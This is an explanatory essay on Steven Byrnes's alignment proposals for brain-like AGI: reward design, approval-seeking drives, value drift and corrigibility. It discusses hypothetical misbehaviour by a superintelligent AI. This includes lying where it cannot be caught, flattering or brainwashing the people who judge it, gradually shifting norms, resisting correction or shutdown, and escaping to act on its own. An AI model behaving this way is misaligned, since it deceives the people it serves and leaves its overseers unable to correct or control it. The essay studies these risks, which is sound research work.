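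Earlier research supports the complaint that reward design is neglected. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* reports that experts typically design reward functions by ad hoc trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Concern for people will probably be much harder to specify than good driving.

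Byrnes includes existing work in this field, such as research on curiosity and on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. One reader of his call doubted that even a cleverly designed single number could remain a safe target for a very capable agent, and saw the reward function as one part of a larger design. Byrnes's own proposal partly fits this view, since it also depends on how the AGI learns and whom it talks to.

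Readers have offered several answers to the call. The most detailed would make the AGI averse to risk, an idea that draws on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The AGI would value wealth w according to the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how cautious it is. However much it gained, u could never exceed 1, so a modest but certain payment could be worth more than a gamble on taking over the world. The proposal's great attraction is that designers wouldn't need to find human concepts inside the AGI. Byrnes objected with a case in which a company pays its AGI for advice on stopping a rival's dangerous AI, and nobody can check the advice beforehand. The following simplified version counts only money, with a payment of $500 and α at 0.002 per dollar:

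| What the AGI does | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels and takes everything | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Gives honest advice that people may reject | 70% | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Gives pleasing advice that won't work | 100% | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Risk aversion may make an AGI less likely to rebel, but it also leads the AGI to tell people what they want to hear. The company could delay payment until it knew whether the advice worked. That might help with ordinary tasks, but in this case nobody would be left to withhold the money if the advice failed.

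The same reader recommended mathematical work on goals that would let people shut an AI down or monitor it. Byrnes replied that such work usually describes what an AI should want, whereas a reward function has to be code that runs. The mathematics generally doesn't specify which variables in a learned world model stand for a human or an off switch. Another reader suggested searching for good reward functions in simulated societies of agents. Byrnes thought that experiments might help set the strengths of the drives, but only after theorists had found a family of reward functions that included some good ones.

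Researchers have also begun to explore using interpretability in training, mostly for present-day networks. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this research against the worry that companies would adopt the methods and ruin their own tools for detecting scheming. In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its hope of steering a model while it learns, instead of repeatedly training, testing and trying again. If this works, it could help an AGI team find and label human feelings, though the team would still have to work out what rule to apply to those feelings.

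Byrnes's notes of July 2026 are the fullest attempt to answer his own call, but he says they fall very far short of a fleshed-out plan with a test for each assumption. Next he wants to compare the large literature on personality with his theory of innate drives. Genes seem to make these drives stronger in some people than in others, much as a programmer might adjust the numbers in a reward function. He hopes to learn which settings produce people who care more about the truth than about saying what others want to hear.

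## Whether the motives would last in an AI more powerful than people

Suppose the team gets its reward function right, and the AGI is honest and considerate in every test. During those tests, people can catch it lying, switch it off and change its code. If it later becomes far more capable than people, they may be unable to do any of this. It will also have come across ideas and technologies its designers never imagined.

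### An agent nobody can catch

Byrnes was unsure for a long time whether an AGI that behaved well would continue to do so once it became powerful. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents his doubts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist begins with Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because discovery is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent AI could think of lies for which discovery would be almost inconceivable, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward makes people of similar power cooperate because they can catch and shame one another, but it doesn't protect people who are much weaker than the agent.

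In the earlier formula for lying, d stood for the displeasure of imagining disapproval. If a lie would gain 1 point and nobody could detect it, the agent stays honest as long as d is above 1. The pessimist claims, in effect, that d fades when there is no real risk of exposure. If d starts at 1.5 and shrinks by 10% with each year of experience, it falls below 1 in the fourth year. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would reach that point in about a day and a half.

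One reader of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* hoped that an AGI would follow norms out of prudence, because it can't foresee whose help it will need. The reader tips waiters in restaurants they will never visit again for much the same reason. Byrnes replied by comparing such norms to the rule that one should wear boots in the snow. Now that he understands the reason for that rule, he sometimes leaves his boots at home, and he does better than someone who always wears them. A clever agent would likewise drop a norm whenever it saw that following it no longer served its goals.

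An optimist would answer that pride could make the motives last. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes describes a man called Alex who greatly admires Hugh, who loves honesty. Alex would be thrilled to have Hugh's approval and may be sure he could get it by deceit. But as soon as Alex thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, even though the real Hugh would be pleased once fooled. Alex therefore dislikes the plan, though other motives could still outweigh his dislike.

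Byrnes compares this with an idea from AI theory. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that an agent can be kept from tampering with its own goal if it judges every plan by the goal it has now. Demski suggested that the same trick might protect the people whose approval an agent seeks:

| What the agent could tamper with | If it wants a good score later | If it judges plans by present standards |
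|---|---|---|
| Its own goal | It rewrites the goal to make it easy to satisfy | It refuses, because rewriting the goal doesn't serve the present one |
| The person who judges it | It deceives or brainwashes the person | It refuses, because the person as they are now would object |

The judge doesn't even have to exist. Some people try to live up to a cartoon character or to Jesus, and nobody can gain a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. (The pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them. The optimist replies that this is very uncommon.)

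Byrnes also examined his own fear of being caught in a lie. He worries about it even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet annoying people in public hardly bothers him when he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he cares mainly about being honest and correct, and only secondarily about what others think. One reader suggested that his confidence might include an expectation that others will eventually agree with him. If so, he still has a future audience in mind.

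An agent that merely fears exposure is no safer than one without that fear, because the fearful agent will wait until it has a better plan.

Another reader asked what would correct an imagined judge that drifted away from what is good. The reader also couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was driven mainly by the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. Byrnes replied that he doesn't need the motive to be common. If a few people sometimes act on pride when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it, then brains can work that way, and he can try to find out how. This is a fair answer about what is possible, but it doesn't explain what would correct the judge. Byrnes says that such pride grows out of a lifetime of real approval. The reader who deliberately imagined a more lenient judge soon felt proud of selfish acts, which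 shows how easily the judge can change.

The pessimist therefore suspects that pride lasts only if one has occasional contact with people who could still discover one's misconduct, because people deteriorate in isolation and power is said to corrupt. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, saying he stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades. Lee's opponents might dispute this, since his government detained some of them without trial. Byrnes adds that if people do need this contact, engineers might find whatever creates the need and adjust it.

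### What experiments on power have found

The most famous experiment on power is a poor guide to how power affects people. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford, and he ended the study after six of the planned fourteen days because guards had become abusive. Recordings later showed that his team had encouraged the guards to be tough. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison with the BBC in 2001, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

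*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder, Pralong and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies that used games with real money. Leaders decided what they and their followers would earn, and could pay themselves more by reducing the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. In the second, with 240 participants, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This favors the pessimist, though both studies came from the same team.

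DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, got results closer to the optimist's view. Students wrote either about a time when they had power or about an ordinary day, and then took up to ten points each from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points on average. Among those who wrote about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, while students who saw being moral as central to who they were took about 5.5. Feeling powerful seems to have strengthened each group's existing tendencies. However, writing about power makes people feel powerful only briefly, and many studies that use this kind of priming have failed to replicate.

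None of these participants had anything like the power of a superintelligent AI, and all of them knew that researchers were studying them. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop by the "desire-first" route, in which an AGI that hates confusion becomes proud of being truthful.

A reader of his earlier post said they might trust a good person with a pill that made them superintelligent, but wouldn't trust anyone with a pill that also made them immortal.

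### Sympathy against pride

Over a long enough time, one motive might gradually override another. Sympathy Reward alone would favor making people blissful whether they wanted it or not, while pride in respecting other people's wishes would discourage this. Byrnes's pessimist expects sympathy to prevail because it is directed at a definite result, whereas the norms an AI respects can change.

Alignment researchers have long described a similar problem called the "nearest unblocked strategy". If people forbid one way of reaching a goal, the agent looks for the closest way they haven't forbidden. Suppose an AGI wants everyone in permanent bliss but takes too much pride in following norms to drug anyone by force. It offers a mild mood treatment, which people like. If people will accept a treatment 5% stronger each year, then after 95 years it will be about 100 times as strong as at the start.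 The AGI will not have broken a norm at any point, and it may never have intended to change one.

The optimist replies that this assumes an AGI motivated by pride wouldn't think ahead. An AGI that could plan for a century would notice that its behavior was gradually changing what people accept. If it cared about respecting people, it would see that change as bad and stop causing it. Human culture drifts with little forethought because nobody is in charge of it, but a single very powerful AGI could look ahead.

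The pessimist thinks the optimist is being inconsistent. The optimist had called pride safe because it isn't a plan to bring about some future result, but now relies on it to make an AGI care about where society will be in a century. The optimist answers that people judge their lives as a story with a past, a present and a future. An AGI could want to be considerate today and also want to have been a good influence on the world. The pessimist replies that these wishes will sometimes conflict, and nothing guarantees that the AGI will then give the distant future enough weight. The optimist agrees, and claims only that the plan might work.

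Foresight alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the outcome also depends on the standard the AGI uses to judge the future. If it is proud of following whatever norms people have at the time, it will foresee that people in 95 years will welcome the treatment, and it will see nothing wrong. To object, it would have to judge that future by what people want today.

Most people would never force anyone into a machine that produced pleasant experiences for life, which is some evidence for the optimist. Byrnes's pessimist accepts that this holds in the short term but suspects that humanity is also drifting toward bliss, only more slowly. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't unsolvable in principle, though a real AGI could easily have the wrong balance of motives.

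One reader doubted that the AGI's motives would stay as designed. The reader argued that in complex agents, the processes that create allies also create adversaries, so an increasingly capable AGI would tend to develop the hostility its designers had left out. The reader didn't explain how this would happen in an AGI whose reward function never rewards hostility.

### When the labels keep learning, and when they stop

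Byrnes's *Notes* describes another problem that arises even if the motives start out well balanced. The AGI needs a source of labels marking which thoughts are about pain, honesty and so on. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he points out that an AGI must keep learning what is true to remain useful, but its programmers could stop it from learning what to want.

Suppose programmers find the AGI's concept of pain and make thoughts of other people's pain unpleasant for it. The AGI works in a hospital, where human raters watch patients and mark who seems to be in pain. A short-term predictor keeps learning from their marks. Surgeons often use muscle relaxants, and very occasionally a patient wakes up during an operation, unable to move or speak. The AGI can tell from the patient's brain activity that they are awake and suffering, and at first it finds this unpleasant.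 But the raters see a calm patient and mark "no pain", so the predictor adjusts. After enough of these cases, the AGI still knows that such patients suffer, but it no longer minds. It may then begin to recommend relaxants without anesthesia if that is cheaper.

Now suppose the programmers switch off the predictor's learning before any of this happens. The AGI still minds when a patient wakes up, but as it keeps studying medicine, its simple concept of pain splits in two. The label stays attached to the pattern that once represented pain, but that pattern now mostly represents nerve signals from damaged tissue, and new patterns represent how the patient feels.

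| Patient | Suffering? | Does the AGI mind if the label keeps learning? | Does it mind if the label stops learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured and crying out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Awake in surgery but unable to move | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unconscious in surgery | No | No | Yes |
| In chronic pain without any injury | Yes | Yes | No |

Learning more slowly wouldn't necessarily help, since the AGI could end up with some of each kind of error. Byrnes suggests that the brain's person detectors learn only when someone is present, but copying that rule wouldn't help either, because these patients are present. An AGI that felt pain itself could check the label against its own experience, but only if its pain stayed similar to ours.

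Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". In *Perils*, he linked pausing such updates with kindness, because people don't unlearn compassion when nobody is around. He now thinks that was a mistake. Pausing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. Compassion also requires a reward that responds to the right thing, such as the belief that someone is happy.

### Fixing values or letting them drift

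The AGI's designers face a similar dilemma about its values as a whole. Unless they lock in certain values, such as the belief that torture is bad, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking values in rules out moral progress and makes the AGI brittle, because a fixed value may not fit a world its designers didn't foresee.

In 2023, Byrnes proposed an extreme version of locking in values. Programmers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AGI, make it an extremely strong desire, and prevent it from ever fading and any other desire from becoming comparably strong. He has since become more pessimistic about this plan. A reader of *6 reasons* argued for letting values change, since nobody today would want an AI committed to the colonial values of the 1600s. The reader thought that an AGI seeking people's approval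 could change along with them, but admitted that powerful groups might capture it, or that majorities might endorse something terrible.

Another reader suggested a middle course, in which the AGI would predict where a change to itself would eventually lead and reject the change if it led to torture, for example. The AGI would need decent values to begin with and some willingness to defer to people, because otherwise it might protect a meaningless preference acquired by chance. This improves on reacting to each piece of feedback as it comes, but an AGI with flawed values could still accept a bad change or reject a good one.

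Byrnes finds both options in both dilemmas unacceptable. He used to reject a plan because it led to the first option, switch to a plan that led to the second, and reject that too, until he felt that no solution could exist. He now thinks this was a mistake, because people would face the same dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to let the labels keep learning and the values change, as they already do in human life. He would then trust the AGI to protect what matters to it.

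An AGI could preserve its values partly by avoiding experiences that would corrupt them, just as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. It could also edit its own learning rates, which people can't do. But an AGI with bad values could use the same methods to keep people from improving those values.

### Welcoming correction or seeking approval

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist. For example, an AGI that wants to cure cancer is less likely to succeed if it stops wanting to. Byrnes gives the example of a man several years into a project to prevent nuclear war. He turns down a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world exactly as it is, because he wants the project to succeed.

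People often welcome changes in what they want, and call it growing wiser. *6 reasons* attributes this to Approval Reward. On Byrnes's account, people mostly want to have the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds. Someone whose friends admire open-mindedness will therefore be glad to change. People also tend to think they should try something else if those they are trying to help dislike the help. An AGI with Approval Reward might find this as natural as people do.

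But the same drive also gives people the ordinary wish to impress others in the future, and with it the usual reasons to resist change. In his *Notes*, Byrnes considers what an AGI might do if its designers aimed for a helpful assistant:

| What the AGI mainly wants | Likely result |
|---|---|
| People's approval now | Flattery |
| People's approval in the long run | Brainwashing |
| To see itself as helpful, as most people understand the word | Flattery again, since few people think it kind to keep pressing a disagreement |
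| To find the truth and share it | Frank advice, which people may not welcome |

*Act based agents* is more hopeful about assistants that follow their users' short-term preferences. It argues that such an assistant can tolerate mistakes about what people want, because even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to know that a user wouldn't approve of being killed. This argument is convincing for gross errors but less so for flattery and subtle manipulation, which people may approve of at every step.

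Some researchers also hope that a roughly corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, and so correct its remaining flaws. Byrnes's pessimist calls this wishful thinking and doesn't see how it applies to brain-like AGI. The optimist suggests that a flattering assistant could still do useful work on tasks that people can check. Byrnes doubts that any such task would be enough to protect the world from somebody else's dangerous AGI.

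Byrnes therefore prefers the AGI that seeks the truth. But it may be open to good arguments and still resist a correction it considers mistaken, just as he doesn't mind annoying people when he thinks he's right. That stubbornness would be an advantage if its supervisors were wrong, but they might be unable to overrule the AGI when it was wrong.

The mathematical work on goals that permit shutdown doesn't rely on human-like motives. But the method that a reader of *Reward function design: a starter pack* recommends assumes that the AI chooses actions for their effects and tries to maximize its reward. The second assumption is a problem for brain-like AGI, which may not care about reward itself.

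Readers also questioned whose approval an AGI would value. Most people don't care what birds think of them, and an AGI might care as little about human opinion. One reader worried that it might seek the approval of its own copies, and that the whole group's values might then drift together. Another thought that people can't easily cheat their inner sense of approval because they can't edit their own minds, whereas an AGI might be able to. Byrnes replied that he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in an AGI, though he has no proof that it can't.

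### Byrnes's own expectations

Byrnes's favorite plan is to build a truth-seeking AGI that can read everything but act only by talking to people. It would work out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and explain the options. He says, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but every alternative he can think of seems worse.

Some of his reasons concern the AGI's motives. If it cared too much about the future, it would escape and act on its own, and if it cared too little, it wouldn't concentrate on what was important. He tentatively thinks there is a workable level in between, because some people seem to have found it. But the AGI's motives could also change before it had invented anything, since thinking seriously about philosophy might be enough to transform its concepts.

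Byrnes's pessimism is only partly about whether human-like motives would last in an AGI. Even if they did, the AGI might not work out how to protect the world, or people might not believe it. Byrnes expects that protecting the world will require something drastic and unpopular, and he doubts that people would do it on an AGI's advice. A superhumanly persuasive AGI could perhaps convince them, but it could also convince them of something false. He also assumes that other groups would build their own AGI within two years at most, and perhaps within months. He thinks human extinction is the probable outcome in that scenario.
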